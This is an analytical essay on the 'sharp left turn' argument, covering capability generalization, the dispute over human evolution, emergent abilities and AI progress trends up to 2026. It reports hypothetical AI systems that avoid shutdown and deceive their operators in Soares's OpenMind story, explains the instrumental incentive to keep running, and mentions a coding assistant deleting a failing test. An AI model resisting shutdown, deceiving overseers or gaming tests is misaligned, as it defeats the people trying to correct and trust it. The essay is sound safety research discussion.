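# Sharp capability generalization as an argument for theory-first alignment research

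## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of them try methods on existing models and keep the ones that work. A smaller group expects those methods to fail once systems become far more capable. They conclude that the field should first work out a theory of what agents and goals are, because a correct theory would apply to strong systems as well as weak ones. In *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022), Nate Soares called the expected point of failure the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training but its good behavior does not.

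The dispute is over which alignment research will still be useful when that happens. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, expects present work to carry forward. New models arrive as successive versions, and he argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." If he is right, experience with this year's model is good preparation for next year's, but if Soares is right, that experience will mislead developers at the one moment when they must not make a mistake.

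### Basic terms

Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not it tends to do it. A chatbot that could write working malware has that capability even if it refuses every request to do so. Alignment is the match between what a system tries to do and what its developers or users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed has a fault in its alignment, though it may be an excellent programmer.

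Generalization is how a system behaves in situations unlike those of its training. Soares gives the example of humans, who reached the Moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those that come later. In a follow-up essay from July 2022, Soares discusses an image classifier for collapsed lungs. Some of the patients in the images already have a chest drain as treatment, and a drain is easier to detect than a collapse. A classifier that has learned to detect drains will score well on those images but miss untreated patients.

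An empirically tuned technique is an alignment method that developers chose because it worked on existing systems. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce more outputs like the highly rated ones.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and optimization are, independent of any one design. Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, lists agency, decision theory and abstraction among the field's topics. A typical question concerns agents that are part of the world they act on. Traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment and assume it has a complete model of that environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when the agent is inside its environment. The agent's model of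 the world must fit within that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as a physical object, with parts that someone could modify and that may work against each other.

Such work involves few experiments. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations* (2025), describes a routine of reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to prove theorems. Altair sees no use in experiments on existing models for this purpose, because those models do not yet display powerful agency, the phenomenon being studied. Anyone who accepts this reason already accepts part of the argument, namely that the systems that matter will differ in kind from current ones.

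Theory-first research is any attempt to reach a principled understanding before relying on methods found by trial and error. Agent foundations is its oldest branch within AI safety.

### Where the argument comes from

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and worked there with Soares, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. MIRI hosts an edited version. Several entries argue that developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to instill good behavior under safe conditions and rely on it under dangerous ones. Yudkowsky calls the first run under dangerous conditions the "first critical try", because a bad enough failure there would leave nobody to learn from it. He also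 expects fast gains in capability to break many of the assumptions behind earlier safeguards at about the same time. His central claim is that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

Soares's essay appeared later the same month as Yudkowsky's list. Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* treats the essay as an elaboration of a point in that list, to which Soares added the name "sharp left turn" and a story.

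In the story, engineers at a fictional company called OpenMind train AI systems in many video games and simulated environments to pursue an objective that the operators have described in English. The training goes well. To make the systems accept being switched off, the engineers train them to let certain "operator-designated" characters remove them from a game. To limit side effects, they train the systems not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They also train the systems on moral dilemmas, and the systems learn the right answers as readily as they learn the answers to other questions. The engineers conclude that alignment was easy and that they were lucky.

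Then one system takes the turn. Its abilities improve quickly in domains far from its training, and only some of the engineers' earlier work still holds. They had trained the system out of a tendency to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training lasts because accurate beliefs help a system pursue nearly any goal. They had also trained it to permit shutdown, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown, and deceives its operators where deception helps. Shutdown gets in the way of nearly any goal, so a system with goals of its own has what the field calls an instrumental incentive to keep running, meaning a reason to seek something because it helps with whatever else the system is after. Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training push toward the same effective ways of thinking, while nothing comparable pushes toward the developers' goals.

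The story is not evidence for Soares's central prediction, which he says he is summarizing without arguing for it. It does show what he would count as evidence. He expects good results like OpenMind's with moral dilemmas before the turn, so he learns little either way when real language models do well on moral questions. He anticipates the complaint that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He answers that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems cross certain capability thresholds without a turn perhaps could too, though he cannot specify the thresholds. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late, and calls this property of his view inconvenient. It is a more serious problem for an outsider trying to judge the view, because success before the turn cannot count against the prediction. The case therefore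 has to rest on the reasoning about why alignment would fail to keep up with capabilities.

### The premises

The full argument for theory-first research runs as follows.

1. At some point the abilities of an AI system will generalize far beyond its training, and will do so abruptly.
2. The alignment that the system learned in training will not generalize with them.
3. Techniques that developers tuned beforehand will therefore fail, and nobody will be able to repair them in time.
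4. A principled understanding of agency would still hold.

Therefore such understanding deserves priority over techniques found by trial.

Soares asserts premises 1 and 2 outright. He also expects existing techniques to fail, which is half of premise 3. He is less definite about whether the failure could be repaired, since he says a solution would either keep a system aligned through the turn "or render it aligned afterwards". His follow-up essay gives a reason to doubt that repair would be easy. Developers correct a neural network by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of its internal numbers. Modern people gained most of their abilities through culture and textbooks, with little change in their genes, and Soares thinks an AI system might likewise gain its new abilities by some route other than gradient descent. More gradient descent might then be too slow or clumsy to remove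 the new faults. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim, that there may be no second attempt, most clearly in his phrase "first critical try".

Premise 4 and the conclusion come more from other writers than from Soares. He comes close to them when he guesses that the problem requires "understanding and mastery" and that a few clever ideas won't solve it. But he also endorses interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. And he estimated in 2022 that, at the pace of the previous decade, the theoretical work of some MIRI-supported researchers would take a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. This estimate is a problem for putting theory first, because a theory that would survive the turn could still arrive decades after it. The argument therefore also has to assume that theorists can make enough progress in the time available.

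Why should a theory hold where a tuned technique fails? John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives the fullest answer in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). Developers mostly work with proxies, measures that track what they want under ordinary conditions. By Goodhart's law, a proxy stops tracking the real aim once someone optimizes hard for the proxy itself. Human ratings are a proxy for good behavior, and a powerful system that maximized ratings would produce a world that looks good to the raters. But some definitions do not break this way. Suppose that engineers want a device to leak no secrets through its radio noise, and they make sure that the noise has zero correlation with the signals inside. A clever adversary can still extract information through more complicated statistics. A small example shows how: let a secret number *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and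 let the noise be *Y* = *X*². The correlation between them is zero, but anyone who sees *Y* = 0 knows the secret. Engineers who aim at zero mutual information do not have this problem. The mutual information of *X* and *Y* is

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log [ *p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, and it is zero only when *X* and *Y* are independent. In that case no amount of ingenuity will get anything about *X* out of *Y*. (In the small example it is about 0.92 bits.) Wentworth calls a formulation of this quality a "True Name" and hopes to find one for notions such as goal, optimization and human values.

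The example shows that such formulations exist, but not that there is one for "goal", and Wentworth concedes that they are hard to find. He also concedes that people have sometimes found a robust method without any theory, which bears on premise 3. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, was obviously secure to its users long before anyone could prove it. An empirically tuned technique might therefore survive the turn too, but Wentworth worries that its developers could not tell beforehand whether it would.

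Soares and Yudkowsky want enough theory to understand which methods work and why, the way engineers understand bridges. They don't require proof that a system is safe. Soares calls the attempt to get provable safety guarantees for AGI "silly", and both would accept a system with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

In August 2022, Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong, then all at the AI company DeepMind, broke the sharp left turn down into three main claims. Claim 1 is that capabilities will generalize to many domains, which is premise 1 without the abruptness. They moved the abruptness into two optional sub-claims that would make the danger greater: capabilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time (1a), and they will do so in a discrete jump (1b). Claim 2 is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition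 from limited to far-reaching generalization. It covers premise 2 and the first half of premise 3. Claim 3, which matches the second half of premise 3, is that humans will be unable to intervene, either because they do not notice what is happening or because they cannot make progress on alignment quickly enough. Premise 4 has no counterpart, since the four were describing a danger and took no position on which research should come first.

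### Two senses of "sharp"

The sub-claims 1a and 1b are optional because "sharp" can refer to two things. It can refer to breadth, where a system goes from being good at what it trained on to being good at nearly everything, including tasks nobody trained it for. It can also refer to speed in calendar time. A system could become broadly capable over ten years, or remain narrow while getting much better at one task in a week.

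Soares defines the turn by breadth: systems start to work very well in domains far from their training, which allow them to reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He expects the change to be quick. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself and gets better at doing so, is one way it could happen, but his definition does not require it. He points out that humans far surpassed other animals without the understanding or control of their own minds needed to redesign them.

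Whether a capability gain is "fast" depends on what it is compared with. Yudkowsky's example of a fast gain is human intelligence, which he describes as a takeoff of some 50,000 years. Farming came about 40,000 years in, and advanced technology, including contraception, came in a burst late in the process. This was fast compared with natural selection, which had no time to restore the link between what people wanted and how many children they had. For AI, the corresponding comparison is with how quickly developers can find and correct a fault.

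Speed therefore matters most for the second half of premise 3. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that if capabilities grow gradually, developers can keep alignment in step by supplying new training data and fixing each failure as it appears. But the commenter warned that past some level of capability, people may no longer be able to tell whether a system's outputs are aligned, and that a less careful developer may simply make a system more powerful.

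Yudkowsky and Soares have since made a version of their argument that depends less on speed. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the future at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. Developers must do their alignment work Before that point, and it has to hold under conditions After it that they had no way to test. Approaching that point slowly gives developers more time to prepare and more systems to study, but it still doesn't let them test their work under those conditions.

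## How a system's abilities could suddenly extend to new domains

Gradient descent changes a neural network in small steps, so anyone who expects the network's abilities to jump has to explain how they could produce a large and sudden result. Soares says little about this in his 2022 essay. Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind list ways it could happen, some of them from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in their post that breaks the sharp left turn down into claims.

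### A common core of reasoning

Yudkowsky, like Soares, expects many kinds of training to push a system toward much the same way of forming beliefs and choosing actions. Early on, the network can score well with a separate trick for each kind of task. Later, gradient descent finds a general procedure for solving unfamiliar problems, and this procedure replaces the tricks. Abilities then improve wherever the procedure applies, even in domains the training didn't cover. The switch could be abrupt because half of a general procedure may be useless, so training would favor the tricks until the procedure worked better than they did.

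If this is right, a system that improves in one field should also improve in neighboring fields without separate training in each. Mathematics provides a partial test. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from before OpenAI's large release of October 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. He found them better at optimization, and suspected that experts at OpenAI had produced a lot of training data for it. His account suggests that these skills are separate and that each depends on its own training.

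On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes them as covering most broad areas of mathematics. In number theory, where Litt had found models weak, the results include a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The proof stunned leading mathematicians, according to *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (The Straits Times, 2026).

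Either a common core or extra training in the weak fields would explain why the weakness disappeared so quickly, and an outsider can't tell which it was without knowing what the model trained on. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives a more specific example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He describes a favorite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". We would expect a general skill to show up in such different problems, at least within mathematics.

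The evidence is thinner elsewhere. In early 2025, Byrnes relayed a report that OpenAI's first reasoning models had improved at new science problems but become slightly worse at poetry. In July 2026, podcast host Robert Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still listed the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. A core of reasoning that worked only on clean problems would be much narrower than the one Yudkowsky has in mind.

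### Learning outside gradient descent

A system could also gain abilities after gradient descent has stopped changing it. The simplest way is to keep notes. A model that writes down what it learns and reads it back later starts each task with more knowledge than it had for the last one. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest that this knowledge could reach a critical point. That might happen if notes about how to work helped the model write better notes, so that the gains compounded. Withholding memory might not prevent this, because a model's outputs can come back to it as inputs. For example, a coding model that extends a program it wrote last month is in effect reading its own notes.

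A network that searches internally, trying several candidate answers before it responds, can get better results from more thinking time without lasting memory or any change to its weights. Its abilities would jump if it found a more efficient way to think. Krakovna and her colleagues imagine a model that reads an explanation of how to reason step by step in some domain, and can then do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. Safeguards that developers had tested on a day's worth of thinking would then have to work on seven times as much.

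A system that can divide a problem among sub-agents, which are copies of itself, becomes more capable when an operator uses more hardware to run more copies. An operator can do this much faster than anyone can train a new model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI then moved its agents to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, and a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a similar breakdown can occur there under a smooth outside force. The whole effort took 88 hours.

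### Capability overhang

A system can also build up skills that aren't yet much use. If many tasks depend on one skill that it lacks, improving its other skills hardly changes its results until it gains that one. Researchers call this unused ability a capability overhang.

Suppose a project takes twenty steps in a row, and a system manages nineteen of them with 99% reliability and the last with 1%. It completes the project with probability 0.99¹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.8%. If the last step becomes as reliable as the others, the figure rises to 82%, even though the other nineteen skills have not changed. If a thousand other projects were held back by the same step, they all become feasible at once.

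One candidate for the missing skill is situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and how its training and deployment work. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest that a system that acquired this knowledge could use it in its plans, and so make better use of abilities it already had. They compare the effect to few-shot prompting, in which a few worked examples lead a model to use an ability that it gained in training but had seemed to lack.

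An overhang explains why a jump might be large and broad, but not why it would be sudden. In the example above, the chance of completing the project rises in direct proportion to the reliability of the last step. If that skill took three years to improve, the projects would take three years to become feasible. For the jump to be sudden, the system has to acquire the missing skill suddenly, which is more plausible for some skills than for others. For example, a system could learn an important fact about its own situation from a single document, but it could hardly learn to run a laboratory that way.

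### Byrnes's three ingredients

Any of these mechanisms could produce one jump and then stop. Byrnes is concerned with progress that keeps going, as human science does. He thinks this requires generating new ideas or variants, selecting the better ones, and accumulating them so that the next round builds on them. Evolution does this through mutation, survival and inheritance. Mathematicians do it too. Byrnes writes that a group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics.

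Generation achieves nothing without selection, as a small calculation shows. Let a language model give each text *x* the probability *p*(*x*), and train it on an unlimited, unfiltered sample of its own output. Training looks for the distribution *q* that minimizes

−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*).

The minimum is at *q* = *p*, so the model stays as it was. To improve, it needs a way to distinguish its good outputs from its bad ones. AlphaZero, a chess-playing system from DeepMind, could learn from games against itself because a built-in simulator determined who had won. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can provide similar feedback by checking formal proofs step by step. But people built modern mathematics without proof assistants, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else, which itself improves with practice. He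 emphasizes discernment because nothing like Lean exists for military strategy, moral philosophy or running a company.

A system with all three ingredients would create its own distribution shift, whereas shifts usually come from outside, as when the climate changes or users start asking for something new. Each discovery opens up options that did not exist before. Human brains, for example, evolved in a world without ice cream, hormonal contraception or video games, and later invented all three. Methods of inquiry still work after such changes, because ideas can be tested against reality in any orderly world, as they were in 17th-century physics and are in modern biotechnology. Byrnes doubts that a system's goals would hold up equally well, for reasons covered under premise 2.

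Byrnes calls the change from systems that cannot learn in this way to systems that can the "sharp left turn". He distinguishes it from larger training runs and from AI systems designing better AI systems, since people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. He says the change could happen in a single training run with a better learning algorithm, but he would bet on something more gradual and mentions a couple of years. That is much slower than the event in Soares's story.

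### The ingredients in 2026

When Byrnes wrote this in early 2025, he judged that public models did not have the full set to any significant degree. They were weakest at accumulating the results of selection. A model may notice a mistake during one conversation and still start the next with the old belief, whereas a person who notices it can drop the belief for good.

The mathematics of 2026 weakens his argument about selection. In the Navier–Stokes project, converting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours after the agents had found it, so for most of the project they had to decide which approaches to pursue without a complete formal proof to guide them. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three results and repaired 14 within four days, which is few for 372 attempts at open problems. Only 21% of the results were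 counterexamples, which a program can sometimes test directly. The models evidently have good judgment in mathematics, but they may have acquired it by training on problems with checkable answers. In that case, it is weak evidence about how they would do in fields without such problems.

People still did much of the selecting at a higher level. OpenAI staff assigned different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents and encouraged them to try various approaches. They used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. They decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of the Euler result, which they gave the agents to work from. Partway through, they switched to a better-trained version of the model when it became available. People chose the problems in October too. In August, Noam Brown of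 OpenAI had said that the company's Astra model "isn’t building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. The model that OpenAI used in September was much stronger, but it also worked on questions that people had set.

The evidence for the full set is weakest on accumulation. Each of the October results took about three hours of ordinary computing, so none came from a long build-up of ideas. The Navier–Stokes agents did build on each other's work for several days, with the help described above. Even a correct proof may add little that others can use. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI to prove a breakdown of the Euler equations and confirmed the proof in Lean. Buckmaster found the models' English explanation barely readable, and the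 two had to start working through the proof step by step so that other researchers could follow it.

Ordinary AI agents now carry knowledge from one session to the next in memory files and documentation. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues for this practice but concedes that real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But in July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still largely treats it as managing context, the text a model has in front of it while it works.

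In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that even good notes cannot replace changes to the numbers a language model learned in training. He imagines a model whose training data contain no linear algebra or anything derived from it. The model is then given a shelf of linear algebra textbooks as context, and Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond them. The concepts depend on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes the whole text through a fixed stack of layers. In Byrnes's view, the stack is too short to build up so many new concepts in order. Moving on to the next token does not help, because the trained numbers have not changed and the model has to make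 sense of the books from scratch. A student with the same books would make progress over some weeks because her brain would change as she read.

Other participants replied that a model can get around the limit by writing, because the bottom layers can read what the top layers worked out. With *L* layers and *T* tokens, the model can then take up to about *T* × *L* steps in sequence. But everything has to pass through single tokens, each of which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. One participant thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that it can absorb quickly, and that automating AI research might not require many new concepts anyway. Another pointed to a method from the company Sakana AI that turns a document directly into a small change to the model's weights. Byrnes did not count this as the real thing. He acknowledges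 that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so this part of the dispute remains open.

How abrupt the change would be depends on which view is right. If notes are enough, accumulation should improve gradually as models get longer contexts and learn to write more useful notes. If Byrnes is right, today's models will lack an ingredient until somebody invents a new way for them to learn, and that ingredient could arrive suddenly.

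Models already generate ideas, people and checking programs select among them, and developers can train the next model on the results. Byrnes doubts that models could do this alone, because he expects a model trained on its own conclusions to lock in its mistakes and make worse ones later. Experiments or human reviewers can reduce this danger by correcting the conclusions, but then people are still part of the process.

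### The dispute over human evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky rely on one historical case in which general abilities grew suddenly, that of human evolution. The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the cause has no counterpart in AI. In most species, he writes, an animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies. Only genes reach the next generation, and evolution changes them slowly. Culture let humans also pass on part of what they had learned.

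Pope estimates that culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly all along, and the jump came when culture began to preserve the large amount that individuals learn, which had previously been lost with each generation.

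AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and Pope doubts that all the tuning OpenAI did for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final run. To repeat evolution's jump, he says, a company would have to build an inner learner with about a billion times more optimization power than the process that shapes it, and then leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps, whose explosions hold no lessons for other carmakers. He accepts that AI progress could still become very fast if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out new training data for themselves. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human case, because there is no stock of wasted learning of that size to draw on.

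Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, disputes the history. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes, including parental teaching, chemical signals and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. He notes that in parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action, so monkeys already had much of the machinery for imitation. If a takeoff required only better transmission, monkeys might be expected to have had one. Kulveit suspects that human culture began a new evolutionary process, in which ideas compete and spread among brains. Such a process has a threshold. If each person who holds an idea passes it to 0.9 new people on average, after fifty generations the number of holders falls to about 0.5% of the original. If each passes it to 1.1 people, the number grows 117-fold. A small change in how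 well people copied one another could therefore have made an enormous difference to culture.

A commenter replied to Kulveit that these channels are far weaker than speech, since beaver dams do not last for many generations and imitation shows how to do something but not why it works. This answers his examples well and preserves much of Pope's claim that human transmission was special, but it leaves open whether language itself had to cross a threshold before culture could take off. Kulveit does not claim to know what started the takeoff. He argues that Pope can dismiss the human case only if its cause is known and absent from AI, and that the cause is not known.

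Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that Pope's conclusion doesn't follow even if the history is right. In his view, if human civilization had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, most people would think a jump in AI less likely, so the fast history that actually happened must make one at least a little more likely. Mowshowitz also sees no need for a factor of a billion, or for anyone to create the inner learner deliberately. The inner learner would only have to be better at the relevant kind of learning than the process that made it. In reply to Pope's hubcap analogy, he says that if the leading carmaker really used landmines, we would learn something about carmakers. He also thinks Pope's two routes to fast progress look a lot like culture, because AI systems that help train other AI systems are doing what people do when they teach their children.

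Byrnes instead objects that Pope explains only how ideas spread. Language models resemble humans in that respect, since they take in enormous amounts of what others have written. But a species could pass on every idea it had and still make no progress if it couldn't tell the good ones from the bad. Byrnes also argues that the human jump wasn't a single event that ended when culture got going. He expects even greater changes over the next 100,000 years, with no further bottleneck to remove. He also rejects Pope's suggestion that an AI system would need to gather new data before it could extend its competence to a new domain. Much of the data already exists, he says, in published papers that nobody has analyzed well. The October results fit this, since OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, some with tools already in the literature. But mathematics doesn't require laboratory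 experiments, so Pope could still be right about biology.

Pope's title goes too far, as Mowshowitz's argument shows. The human case is some evidence that general abilities can take off, though it is weak evidence because it is a single case with a disputed cause. Pope's argument about the size of a jump holds up better. Kulveit pointed out that AI does have a bottleneck like the one Pope describes, since GPT-4 loses what it is told in one chat when the user opens another. Deployed models lose most of what they work out, but the amount is far smaller, relative to training, than the loss Pope describes in evolution. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, so about eighty projects of that size would produce more text than a training set of ten trillion tokens. Even if all the models in use discarded a thousand times as much text as they had trained on, saving every word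 would recover only a millionth of the billionfold disparity Pope sees in evolution. A thousandfold increase in usable experience could still bring a very fast change in ability, provided that something could pick out the parts worth keeping.

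## Whether AI progress has been abrupt or gradual

Premise 1 predicts a sudden gain in general ability, and the record of existing models can show whether anything like that has happened so far. A gain supports the premise if it is larger than expected from earlier progress and extends to many kinds of task, including some that developers did not train for. A steep rise on one test is not enough, because developers may have trained hard for that test, or its scoring may have hidden earlier improvement.

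Progress can depart from its trend in two ways. In a break, a model has abilities that the old trend would have produced only much later. In a faster trend, each model still improves modestly on the last, but the improvements come more quickly. A break fits Soares's story better because it leaves developers without intermediate systems to study.

Abrupt and gradual progress are hard to tell apart on a graph because ability has no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses the "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from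 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model that moved quickly through the easy range would seem to have jumped when it had improved only a little. The long-run rate of growth is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

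### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The best-known claim of sudden gains comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. They collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called such abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the scores of GPT-3 models on simple arithmetic stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

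Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps resulted from how the tests were scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only when the model rates the correct option highest. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the scores rose steadily instead of leaping. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

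Suppose, for example, that a task takes 50 steps, every step must be correct, and errors are independent. A model with accuracy *p* on each step completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 21.8% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 95.1% |

The success rate can rise from about 0.5% to about 60% without any sudden change inside the model. An observer who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no progress and then a surge, but could have had warning by recording single steps.

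This explains the surge but doesn't make it harmless. If an attack on a computer network needs every step to succeed, the victim also cares only about whether the attack is finished. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack of this kind, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. It used the simulation to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, but that it took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could do the same to a well-protected company.

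A rise in the success rate can also come from a real and sudden change in the model. In the 50-step example, a model with 0.90 accuracy might learn to notice and repair nine out of ten of its own errors. This would raise its effective accuracy to 0.99 and its success rate from 0.5% to 60%, even if its first attempts at each step were no better. Every other long task would benefit too. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that scoring can create the appearance of a jump, which is a good reason to distrust old reports of emergence, but their result does not rule out a general skill like this arriving suddenly.

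### Predicting where the thresholds lie

If smooth progress underlies most apparent jumps, developers should be able to predict a threshold by measuring the right thing, but later research suggests this is difficult. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from how well a model predicts text in general. They found that a simple trend fitted well in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

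Chance is part of the reason progress can look abrupt. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, each model either learned the skill or failed to, with few results in between. The probability of success changed smoothly with model size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size would see a jump, at a size that depended partly on luck. Developers of the largest models are in this position because they can't afford to repeat a training run many times.

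For the largest models, the main forecasting tool is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after that first stage. Loss is much less informative about particular abilities. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against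 a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

A developer can therefore forecast a model's average capability better than when a specific skill will appear. This is a problem if the dangerous threshold is something like situational awareness. Better tests would help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

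### The record from 2024 to 2026

The clearest departure from trend came in 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of ability. On three of them, the curve that fit best had a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Their doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5, which raised yearly growth from 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

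The gains were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies had deliberately trained their models. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which was built from a machine learning test called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and companies had not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so it could have missed a small change. Still, this pattern suggests that the new training method mostly improved the skills developers targeted.

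It is less clear whether the 2024 change began a series of accelerations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but that the industry's trend did not double twice. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times, whereas others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents that help its researchers. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a jump with the Mythos family, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, matched the data quite well. Such a curve is easy to fit to a few points, so the fit can't show what caused the change.

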